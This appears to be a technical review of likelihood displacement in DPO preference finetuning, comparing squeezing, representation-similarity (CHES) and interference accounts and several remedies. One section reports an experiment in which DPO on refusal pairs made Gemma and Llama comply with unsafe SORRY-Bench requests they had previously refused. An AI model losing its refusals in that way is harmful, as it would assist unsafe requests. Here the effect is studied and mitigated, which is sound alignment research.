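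To test this, Ren trained a small model that predicts each token only from the one before it. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, and the chosen and rejected sequences were random and equally long. Training only on the chosen sequences made the predictions flatter. Training on pairs, with upward and downward pushes of equal strength, made them more concentrated. Ren attributes the flattening to the upward pushes and the concentration to the downward ones.

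The experiment shows that paired pushes do not keep a distribution balanced, but squeezing may not be the only reason. With random sequences, the pushes cancel on average, but chance differences between them accumulate in the logits. Some logits will drift well above the others, which concentrates the predictions even if no push systematically favors the most likely token. A version of the experiment with structured sequences, in which the same tokens tend to follow each context, would be closer to language.

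### How squeezing could reach scrambled text

DPO penalizes tokens only in the context of a rejected response, so the effect can reach scrambled text only through K, the kernel from the similarity view. Ren writes that how much the effect spreads depends on how strong the squeezing is where the penalty applies, how similar the two contexts are for the network, and what the model currently predicts in the other context.

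Ren uses this to explain why even the chosen responses fall. In each epoch, a chosen response gets one strong upward push from its own training and a weaker downward push from the rejected response paired with it. The rejected responses to the other 4,999 prompts each lower its score slightly, and these effects add up. A scrambled text gets no upward push of its own, so its score should fall faster. Ren treats scrambled texts as good indicators of this general downward pressure because they resemble neither response in a pair.

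The chosen responses to the other 4,999 prompts could in principle add up to an equally large upward pressure. Ren argues that upward pushes raise the probability of different tokens in different answers, so their effects are mostly local, whereas downward pushes all shift probability toward whatever is already likely. Together, the downward pushes would concentrate the model's predictions in general. The next word in a scrambled text is seldom the model's most likely prediction, so this would lower the text's score at many positions.

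Ren has some direct evidence for this. During DPO, the score of the most likely token rose consistently along both the chosen responses and random word sequences, so the predictions became more concentrated even where the preceding words made no sense. This is the closest link between squeezing and the falling scores of scrambled texts, but it doesn't show which tokens gained probability. A model that had come to assign more probability to grammatical continuations could show the same rise.

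Squeezing explains less about SFT, where the score of scrambled text also falls even though training penalizes nothing. In the worked example, a step that rewards the most likely token changes the probabilities to 0.913, 0.060, 0.018 and 0.009. The third token loses 0.11 points, about an eighth of what it loses when training penalizes the last token, which fits the slower fall during SFT. But if the correct token is the last one, rewarding it also raises the probabilities of the second and third tokens, to 0.137 and 0.041. Whether SFT lowers the scores of unlikely tokens therefore depends on how well the model already predicts the training answers, as well as on softmax.

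### Where the probability goes during DPO

Ren and Sutherland used the score of the most likely tokens to find where the lost probability went. This score rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while the responses they tracked became less probable. The 50-point rise was larger than the 40-point rise for the chosen responses during SFT. For a 100-token answer, the typical probability of the most likely token would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

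This score is calculated along the words of the chosen response, so its rise is not a gain for any text the model would write itself. The model's predictions along the chosen responses became more concentrated, as expected from squeezing, but other causes of concentration would also raise the score.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after preference finetuning. If a few tokens have very high probabilities, the model can keep generating the same phrases. They print two such replies from their own models, one of which repeatedly thanks the user. They do not report how often this happened, so it is unclear how closely repetition follows the score of the most likely token.

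The length of SFT before DPO provides another test. Longer SFT should strengthen squeezing because it makes the model's predictions more concentrated and, in its later stages, lowers the scores of rejected responses. When DPO followed ten epochs of SFT, off-topic texts lost up to about 200 points. When it followed one epoch, they lost only about 120, no more than without SFT, so the evidence for a steeper fall comes mainly from the ten-epoch run. The steeper fall is also harder to see in scrambled texts, whose plots cover about the same range in all three runs.

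Ten epochs of SFT change a model in many ways, including how training on one text affects others. The comparison is consistent with the squeezing account but cannot separate the effect of concentrated predictions from that of improbable rejected responses. Separating them would require changing the probability of the rejected responses more directly.

### Making the rejected responses likely first

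Ren and Sutherland trained the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses during SFT, then ran ordinary DPO. If penalties do the most damage when applied to unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely first should reduce the damage.

The scores changed largely as expected. The extra training raised the scores of the rejected responses considerably, while those of the chosen responses followed almost the same curve as in ordinary SFT. When DPO began on Anthropic-HH, the score of the most likely token dropped sharply, as it should if the penalty now applies to likely tokens. Other responses then lost probability more slowly than in the ordinary procedure. On UltraFeedback, the score of the most likely token rose more slowly at the start of DPO.

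They also checked whether the answers improved. They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on Anthropic-HH with two epochs of either ordinary SFT or SFT on both responses, then had the models answer 1,000 test questions after different amounts of DPO. Two other language models picked the more helpful answer. The table shows how often the model trained on both responses beat the ordinary one.

| Epochs of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
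|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The new procedure was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, as one would expect if its benefit came from gentler penalties. The size of the benefit varied by judge, though, and with Claude as judge there was hardly any after two epochs. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate replies, which they found were less common with the new procedure, so the table may understate its advantage.

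Adding the rejected responses also doubled the amount of SFT data, and so doubled the number of updates in two epochs. More SFT is unlikely to explain the slower fall by itself, since ten epochs of ordinary SFT made the fall steeper. But the two procedures also produced different reference models, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the remedy works than it does for any explanation of why.

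### Weakening the penalty on unlikely responses

A more targeted intervention leaves SFT unchanged and reduces the penalty only when a rejected response has become improbable. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, do this by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If s is 0.20, the gate is 0.99 and the penalty is almost unchanged. At 0.10 it is 0.5, at 0.05 it is 0.08, and it never falls below 0.007. Training treats the gate as a constant, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the gate. A second version replaces the mean with the probability at the lowest tenth of the tokens and uses a threshold of 0.005. Its gate never falls below 0.44.

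They tested both versions, called Gate-DPO, on Pythia 410M with the Anthropic-HH dataset. They compared these with ordinary DPO, Ren and Sutherland's remedy and three other DPO variants. DPO-Shift scales down the rejected response's term on the same schedule for every pair. IPO sets a finite target for the gap between the two responses, and Cal-DPO pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed value. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the model before DPO.

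| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, lowest tenth | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

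Under ordinary DPO, the score of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 points, and that of the unrelated responses fell slightly more. The score of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85, again in the direction that squeezing predicts, but by much less than in Ren and Sutherland's run. With the gate based on average probability, the score of the unrelated responses hardly fell, and the chosen responses became more probable.

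According to Mouiche and Bahi's appendix, the unrelated group combines all three kinds of off-topic text and both kinds of scrambled text from the original probe set. They do not report separate averages for each kind. If each kind has equal weight, a change of −27.55 could mean that all five kinds lost that much, or that the off-topic texts lost about 6 points each and the scrambled ones about 60. The experiment shows that the gate protects this mixed group, but not how much it protects scrambled text.

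IPO and the first gate produced the same gap of 8.48, but unrelated responses fell by 7.82 points with IPO and by only 1.42 with the gate. A smaller gap therefore cannot be the whole reason for the gate's success. However, IPO and Cal-DPO avoided most of the fall seen under ordinary DPO without checking whether a rejected response was improbable, so much of the damage under ordinary DPO may come from continuing to widen gaps that are already large.

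Ren and Sutherland's remedy worked less well here than in their own experiment, where the chosen responses also fell more slowly. Here it reduced the fall in unrelated responses by about a quarter but left the chosen responses at −12.20, no better than ordinary DPO. They used a larger model from a different series, so the remedy may not work equally well on every model. Teaching the model the rejected responses can only delay the problem, because DPO then makes them improbable again. The gate, by contrast, keeps adjusting to their probability throughout training.

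The gate also shrinks the rejected response's contribution to the margin, which makes the pair look less well separated than it is, so the loss keeps pushing the chosen response up for longer. Mouiche and Bahi found that this push faded more slowly in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Some of the gain in chosen responses may therefore come from the longer push and not from reduced squeezing. A control could test this by applying the weaker penalty while keeping the push on the chosen response the same as in ordinary DPO.

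How far chosen responses fall varies greatly between models. On Anthropic-HH, they lost 6.24 points in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Rejected responses in LLaMA-7B also fell by just 0.88, so DPO had barely moved that model's scores. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses gained 1.13 points under ordinary DPO. Results can also vary for the same model. Mouiche and Bahi give the fall for Pythia 410M under ordinary DPO as 11.90 points in one analysis and 4.84 in another, although they describe the training budget as the same. The gate improved the scores in both analyses, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

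There is little evidence so far that the gate improves answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. The judges chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer, even if it was badly written. One DPO model, asked to describe the sea from a beach, repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. It still beat a gated model that explained how to make a 3D model from a photograph.

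### Squeezing as a problem of curvature

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same simplified model but follow the whole error, p − e_y, instead of one output at a time. They relate its growth to curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes when the logits move in a given direction. For softmax, the curvature matrix is

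H = diag(p) − p pᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small training step multiplies the error by approximately I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. In ordinary training, the error therefore shrinks fastest in directions of high curvature. A penalty reverses the sign, so the error grows fastest in those directions. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, the direction of highest curvature mostly trades probability between the two likeliest tokens.

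This suggests a remedy called sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. Luo and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps and a shift in the right direction, the most likely other output gains less probability than under ordinary training. Under further conditions, the penalized output also loses less probability.

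They checked this on an artificial problem with three classes. They trained the model to predict class 0, then penalized class 1. Class 0 became more probable and classes 1 and 2 less probable, although training had not penalized class 2. Sharpness-aware minimization reduced the effect when the shift had the sign that the theory requires and increased it when the shift had the opposite sign. The theory predicted both results, which supports it more strongly than an improvement alone would.

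Luo and colleagues also ran DPO on GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B. With their method, the chosen responses became more probable, the rejected ones lost probability more slowly, and the model's most confident responses stopped gaining probability. To save time, they developed a version that shifts only the output layer and slows training by about 2–3%.

The improvement in answers was modest and depended on the size of the shift. On Anthropic-HH, Pythia 2.8B trained with ordinary DPO won 70.5% of comparisons against the SFT model. The best setting raised this to 72.3%, but a shift ten times smaller lowered it to 69.5%, and one ten times larger lowered it to 68.5%. In comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, all three settings did better than ordinary DPO.

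The curvature account explains how probability shifts between likely outputs better than it explains the scores of nonsense. If a token's probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, the error hardly changes, but the score of the text containing it drops by 2.3 points. Luo and colleagues tracked only chosen, rejected and most confident responses, so it is still untested whether limiting this growth would also slow the fall in scrambled text's scores.

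## The view that the model's internal representation decides what moves

Squeezing depends on how improbable the rejected response is. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) instead trace likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen responses' scores, to how similarly the network represents the chosen and rejected responses. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

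### A single prompt with one-token answers

Razin and colleagues began with a much simplified form of preference finetuning. They used the Persona dataset, in which each prompt contains a statement and the model replies with a single token to show whether it agrees. They trained each model for one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows how far the chosen token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and which tokens gained probability.

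| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variant of "no" | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no" | yes, Yeah |
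| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

The variants differ only in a capital letter or a space before the word, so Llama's drop from 0.99 to 0.03 would hardly change the answer a user sees. Training did damage when the two answers meant nearly the same thing, because tokens with the opposite meaning then gained probability too. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they skipped SFT or replaced DPO with IPO.

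These runs show that displacement does not require long responses, prior SFT or interference from other training examples. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause when a model with 8 billion parameters has only one answer to learn.

### How "Yes" can gain when training prefers "No" to "Never"

A language model's last layer computes each token's logit as the dot product of the hidden representation h, a vector that summarizes the context, and the token's unembedding W, a vector that is the same in every context. When the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points the same way, even if the token is in neither response.

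Suppose unembeddings have two components, one for agreement and one for plainness. "No" has (−4, 2), "Yes" has (4, 2), and "Never", which is more negative and more emphatic, has (−6, −2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (2, 4), so training moves h towards answers that are much plainer and slightly more agreeable. "Yes" fits that description better than "No". If h starts at (−0.25, 1), one step of size 0.1 has the effect shown in the table.

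| Token | Before | After, if h can change | After, if h is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Never | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Yes | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The loss falls in both cases, because "No" becomes more probable relative to "Never".

Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's score is under more downward pressure the larger this quantity is:

⟨W⁺, W⁻⟩ + Σ π(z | x) ⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩

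Angle brackets stand for dot products, and the sum covers all tokens z outside the pair. The first term is large if the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large if other likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction h is moving. Among the tokens outside the pair, those that align best with this direction gain the most probability.

The last column of the table illustrates Razin and colleagues' objection to squeezing as the cause of displacement. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect for a model in which h is fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that training such a model on one pair of single tokens never makes the chosen token less probable, because the upward push on it outweighs any decrease caused by the penalty. They conclude that an explanation of displacement has to include changes in h.

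That proof covers only one-token responses. In longer responses, the same unembeddings are used in many contexts, and the paper's formula for that case allows a chosen response to lose probability even if every h stays fixed. So the objection shows that displacement can happen without squeezing, but squeezing may still be a cause in ordinary training.

### The CHES score

To extend the analysis to longer responses, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden representation of every context as a separate set of trainable numbers and ignore the layers that produce it. The change in the chosen response's score then includes the dot products between hidden representations at all pairs of positions. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Most of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to 1. The result is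 the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The CHES score is H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ is the sum of the hidden representations at all positions of the chosen response and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The first term estimates how much penalizing the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The second estimates how much raising the probability of each chosen token also raises the probability of the rest of the chosen response. If H⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected response with H⁻ = (4, 1) gives a score of 13 − 10 = 3, while one with H⁻ = (−1, 3) gives 0 − 10 = −10.

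This is a simple version of K, the kernel from the similarity view. For two different contexts in the simplified network, K is the dot product of their hidden representations times the identity matrix. An update that raises a token's logit in one context therefore raises the same token's logit in the other, in proportion to that dot product. This simple version needs only one pass through the network per response, unlike the full kernel.

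CHES also depends on response length. If H⁺ is (3, 1) and the rejected response has twice as many tokens as the preferred one but the same average representation, H⁻ is (6, 2) and the score is 10. At equal length, the score would be 0. More than 99% of the relevant dot products were positive for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, so extra rejected tokens almost always raise the score. A length-normalized version uses the average representation of each response instead of the sum.

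### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

Razin and colleagues tested CHES on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, using OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They ranked all pairs by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, at the lowest CHES scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They ran DPO separately on each subset and measured the average change in the chosen responses' scores. The UltraFeedback results are averages over three runs.

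As predicted, in every model the chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher CHES scores and gained probability in subsets with low scores. Neither edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement in 2024, nor the dot product of the two responses' final hidden representations predicted these drops. When Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by either of these similarity measures, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset.

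Length could account for part of this success. The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in pairs with high CHES scores, and tended to be shorter in pairs with low scores. A longer rejected response adds more downward pushes to each update, whatever its content. Ranking the pairs by length difference alone would show how much the hidden representations add beyond length.

### Training to refuse that made models comply

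In an experiment on safety, Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two responses to every request. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both were of the same type. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs and kept the rest for testing.

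The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test requests. For over 70% of the requests, both the chosen and the rejected response were refusals. For these, DPO penalized one refusal while promoting another that the network represented in much the same way, as with "No" and "Never". The chosen refusals lost probability, and the models began to comply with some requests they had previously refused.

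Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Subsets of up to 15% gave similar results, but larger ones again led to fewer refusals. Adding an SFT term for the chosen responses to the loss also raised the refusal rate, but by less. The smaller amount of data might explain why the filtered set did less damage, but not why refusals increased.

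Razin and colleagues also trained on the benchmark's own responses, which various other models had written and people had labeled. The chosen responses in this dataset became more probable, and refusals did not fall. This is hard to explain by squeezing alone, because the responses the trained models had written themselves were fairly probable when training began, and the benchmark's were presumably less so. If improbable rejected responses were the main cause of displacement, the benchmark's responses should have done more harm.

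The comparison is confounded, because the chosen responses from other models probably also started with lower scores and so had more room to rise. The models' own rejected responses also became less probable as training went on, so squeezing could have contributed later. Above all, the experiment tracks refusals and chosen responses but no off-topic or scrambled text, so it cannot show whether similar pairs make the scores of such text fall faster.

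### One pair compared with a whole batch

Kim and colleagues start from the loss. In their theory, a DPO step makes a response more probable if it wins more of its comparisons in the data than expected from the model's implicit rewards, and less probable if it wins fewer. The expected win rate is one half at the start of training, so responses that always win become more probable and those that always lose become less probable. The probability of a response that never appears in the data does not change, which matches their proof that the loss does not determine the probabilities of such responses.

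On this theory, the scores of the purple cat response and a shuffled sentence should not change at all. The score of a response that always wins should never fall, because the predicted win rate approaches 1 but never reaches it. Both predictions conflict with the curves from real models.

The conflict arises because the theory treats each response as having its own parameters, while a real language model shares parameters across responses. In the theory's formula, the change in a response's score depends on the square of that response's own gradient. The formula has no products of the gradients of two different responses, which K measures.

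Kim and colleagues tested a real model with 64 prompts and four responses to each. GPT-4o wrote a chosen response, a rejected response and an independent third response. People then edited the third so that it differed from the other two in meaning and style. The fourth was a close variant of the chosen response, with synonyms, paraphrases or changed punctuation. Kim and colleagues do not name the model used in this test, though their main experiments use an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They plot the changes without giving numbers.

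They first trained the model for a single step on one pair, measured the probabilities of the four responses to that prompt, and repeated this for every pair from the same starting point. The probability of the chosen response rose, that of the rejected one fell, and that of the independent response hardly changed. The close variant of the chosen response also became more probable, even though it was not in the training data. They then trained for one step on all the pairs together, and many chosen responses became less probable.

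They attribute the difference to "semantic spillover", meaning that the gradient from one pair also changes responses with related meanings in other pairs. Some interference between examples is a reasonable inference, because training on each pair alone had raised the probability of its chosen response. But they did not vary how related the prompts were, so the test does not show that shared meaning was responsible. Their formula for the batch step also adds the gradients instead of averaging them, which can make the step up to 64 times as large and the theory's approximation less accurate. Repeating the step with a learning rate 64 times lower would show whether interference remains.

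The single-pair result seems to contradict the runs on Persona, in which training on one pair made the chosen token less probable, but those runs had many steps and used tokens the model had already learned during SFT. Ren and Sutherland also saw the probability of chosen responses rise briefly at the start of DPO and then fall, so a rise after one step does not predict the outcome of a full run.

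The same caution applies to unrelated text. In Ren and Sutherland's longest DPO runs, eight epochs are 10,000 updates on four pairs each. An off-topic text that loses 200 points over such a run loses an average of 0.02 points per update, or 0.005 per pair. A loss of 0.005 points lowers the text's probability by about half a percent, which would be easy to miss on a plot that also shows the chosen and rejected responses. So an effect close to zero after one step is compatible with a large one after thousands.

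### Softmax or interference between examples?

The results so far suggest two reasons why unrelated text could fall: squeezing, or side effects that add up over many related examples. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for one-token answers that helps to separate the two. It gives the effect of a pair for another prompt x′ on the current prompt x. For any token that appears in neither response of that other pair, the change in score is proportional to

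( π(y′⁻ | x) − π(y′⁺ | x) ) × ⟨h_x, h_x′⟩

Here y′⁺ and y′⁻ are the other pair's chosen and rejected tokens, and their probabilities are the ones the model assigns after the current prompt. The dot product was always positive in the Persona prompts that Razin and colleagues checked, so the token's probability falls whenever the model finds the other pair's chosen answer more probable than the rejected one after the current prompt.

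Suppose the other pair has "Sure" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 after the current prompt. The first factor is then −0.2 for every token outside the pair, including "Yes" and "purple", so their scores all fall at the same rate. If SFT has made chosen answers generally more probable than rejected ones, most pairs in the dataset will lower the scores of tokens outside the pair.

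This is interference, because its strength depends on how similarly the network represents the two prompts. But it also works through softmax. The logits of "Yes" and "purple" don't change, and these tokens lose probability only because the logit of "Sure" rises and increases the sum in the denominator. Tokens that were never in the pair can therefore lose probability without any preference against them.

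This effect still differs from squeezing because it shifts probability to the other pair's chosen token, even if that token wasn't already the most likely. Squeezing favors the most likely token and starts once the chosen and rejected texts have diverged, so both effects can operate in ordinary DPO.

Ren and Sutherland take a similar position. They write that most of the two papers' conclusions agree and that their accounts of squeezing "do not contradict each other", but that a full explanation needs more detailed analysis. They accept that the two pushes can cancel when the contexts coincide, but note that squeezing is more complicated on whole sequences, where the relative strength of the pushes depends on how K relates the observed text to each response.

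The equations support the claim that the accounts are compatible, but they don't show how much each effect contributes to the fall in scrambled text's score. Ren and Sutherland tracked scrambled text but didn't control how similar the responses in each pair were. Razin and colleagues did control this, but their study didn't include scrambled text. Kim and colleagues included unrelated responses, but all of them were fluent, and the test lasted only one training step.

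### An experiment that could decide

A better test would vary the similarity between the two responses in each training pair and change as little else as possible. Researchers could keep the same prompts and chosen responses and pick two rejected responses per prompt, one with a high length-normalized CHES score and one with a low one. The two rejected responses would need the same length and the same average log-probability per token under the reference model. Without this matching, the more similar responses would probably also have higher log-probabilities, because SFT makes text that resembles the chosen response more likely.

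Experimenters would then train one model on the similar pairs and another on the dissimilar ones, regularly scoring the same off-topic and scrambled texts after test prompts. If only the improbability of the rejected responses matters, the probability of the scrambled texts should fall about equally in both runs. A clear difference would show that the representation of the pairs matters too. CHES does not predict which run would show the larger fall, because it concerns the chosen response. Similar pairs could lower the probability of scrambled text less at each step, since their upward and downward pushes on a third text largely cancel, but they might need more steps to reach the same margin. Experimenters should therefore compare the runs both at equal numbers of steps and at equal margins.

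A second pair of runs could repeat the experiment with a weaker penalty. *Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. With equal weights and the same margin, the penalty on the rejected response's score starts at 50% of its strength in ordinary DPO and falls to about 9% once the response is ten times less probable than under the reference model. If squeezing causes most of the fall in scrambled text's score, this change should make that fall considerably smaller for both kinds of pair.

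The runs should also record which tokens gain probability at each position in the scrambled texts. Under squeezing, the tokens that were already the most likely before training should gain. Under interference, tokens that occur in the chosen responses to other prompts should gain, even if they were not the most likely before training.

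## Whether the model has learned to prefer relevant and well-formed text

A language model could give off-topic and scrambled texts low scores even if finetuning had taught it nothing about relevance or grammar. Finetuning has taught a preference for relevance only if the model favors fitting responses by more than it did before finetuning, including for texts and prompts it never trained on. The higher scores must also result from the response fitting its prompt, which one can check by scoring the same response after its own prompt and after an unrelated one. For well-formed text, one can compare the scores of a response and the same words in random order.

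Preference pairs normally contain no irrelevant or scrambled text, because both responses are fluent attempts to answer the prompt. The DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the pairs. If a model learns to prefer relevance or normal word order from such pairs, it must generalize from choices between ordinary answers.

### Three measures of the same texts

The three common measures of how much a model favors a text are the text's absolute score, its implicit reward (the change in score from the reference model, multiplied by β) and the gap between its score and that of the chosen response. The table shows all three for made-up scores similar in size to those in Ren and Sutherland's Anthropic-HH runs, with β = 0.1.

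| Response | Score before DPO | Score after DPO | Implicit reward | Gap before DPO | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −140 | −160 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected | −120 | −260 | −14 | −20 | 100 |
| Off-topic | −170 | −270 | −10 | 30 | 110 |
| Scrambled | −400 | −520 | −12 | 260 | 360 |

The scrambled text has by far the lowest absolute score, but the rejected answer has the lowest implicit reward. The off-topic sentence has a higher implicit reward than either. The gap between the chosen response and each other text gives the same ranking as the absolute score, because it subtracts each score from the same number, but it also shows how much of a difference comes from DPO. The chosen response went from 20 points behind the rejected one to 100 points ahead, whereas 260 of the 360 points between the chosen and scrambled responses were there before DPO.

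The derivation of DPO treats the implicit reward as a measure of quality. By that measure, the model in these made-up figures would have learned that a random string of words is a better reply than the rejected answer, and no human judge would agree. The implicit reward is therefore a poor guide to quality for texts unlike those in the training pairs. Actual results are not far from the made-up ones. In Ren and Sutherland's small Qwen model, rejected and scrambled responses ended up with about equal implicit rewards. In Mouiche and Bahi's run with ordinary DPO, the unrelated texts fell slightly further than the rejected responses.

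The absolute score has a different weakness. Scrambled texts scored very low from the start of SFT, so their low scores must come mostly from pretraining, when the models learned from ordinary text that words rarely occur in such an order.

A widening gap can also be misleading, because it can result from training that changes both scores by the same proportion. If training made every score 10% more negative, the chosen response would fall from −140 to −154 and the scrambled one from −400 to −440, so the gap would grow from 260 to 286 points.

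### Word order in the original curves

Early in SFT, the scores of test-set responses rise by a few points, while those of shuffled unrelated texts fall. The models train on neither, and the shuffled texts are probably test-set responses with their words rearranged. This is the original study's best evidence that finetuning strengthens a model's expectation of normal word order. The effect is small, though, and both scores fall later in SFT.

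DPO does not clearly strengthen a preference for well-formed text. When it followed ten epochs of SFT, scrambled texts lost roughly as many points as fluent off-topic ones. If DPO had taught the models to favor well-formed text, the scrambled texts should have lost clearly more. These values were read from plots, which is too rough to exclude a small difference, but a large one would be visible.

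### Implicit and explicit reward models

Any DPO-trained model can also be used as a reward model, by comparing the implicit rewards of two new responses and choosing the one with the higher value. An explicit reward model has a separate output layer that turns the language model's hidden representation of the prompt and response into a single number. Comparing the two types on unfamiliar texts shows how far the preferences in a model's own probabilities generalize.

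Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on that dataset and five others. On new examples from the training dataset, the two types did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the accuracy of the implicit reward dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

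A 3% difference leaves most rankings unchanged, but it can matter when a model trains on its own judgments. Lin and colleagues used each type of reward model to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The share of answers that beat GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They gave both types the same language models, training pairs and loss, so that only the way of computing the reward differed. In a small experiment with the Persona prompts, they wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. Both types ranked these responses perfectly, even when the prompts were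 new.

They then replaced the responses with paraphrases. The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had therefore reversed the order, so that a paraphrased "no" nearly always got a higher implicit reward than a paraphrased "yes".

The difference was smaller with real preference data. The next table shows the average accuracy of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

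| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New examples from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

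The reversal on Persona is an extreme case, because the implicit reward models still ranked 60% of the paraphrased and translated pairs correctly after training on UltraFeedback. Ren and Sutherland's DPO curves also show the correct order for paraphrases. Implicit reward models can also generalize better than explicit ones, as they did when the subject changed from conversation to mathematics and code.

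### Why a good synonym can lose more than an absurd word

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one training step changes the reward of an unseen response. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed. The explicit reward then changes in proportion to

⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the unseen, chosen and rejected responses, each together with its prompt. An unseen response gains if the network represents it more like the chosen response than like the rejected one, whatever words it contains.

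The implicit reward depends on individual tokens as well. The reason is the coefficient for each pair of positions, which Razin's 2024 study set to 1 to obtain the CHES score. Here its exact value matters:

ρ = (1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − q(unseen token) − p(training token) + ⟨p, q⟩

Here p is the model's prediction at the position in the unseen response, and q is its prediction at the position in the training response.

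Suppose both predictions are 0.5 for "Yes", 0.4 for "Sure" and 0.1 for "Well", and the chosen response contains "Yes". The coefficient is 0.42 if the unseen response also has "Yes" there, −0.48 if it has "Sure", and −0.08 if it has "purple", whose probability is close to zero. Raising the probability of "Yes" therefore lowers the score of "Sure", a good synonym, six times as much as that of "purple", because "Sure" had a much higher probability to begin with. A preference for relevance would lower the score of "purple" more.

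The rejected response has the reverse effect, raising the scores of alternatives to its own wording. Together, the two effects can explain why the order of the Persona paraphrases reversed.

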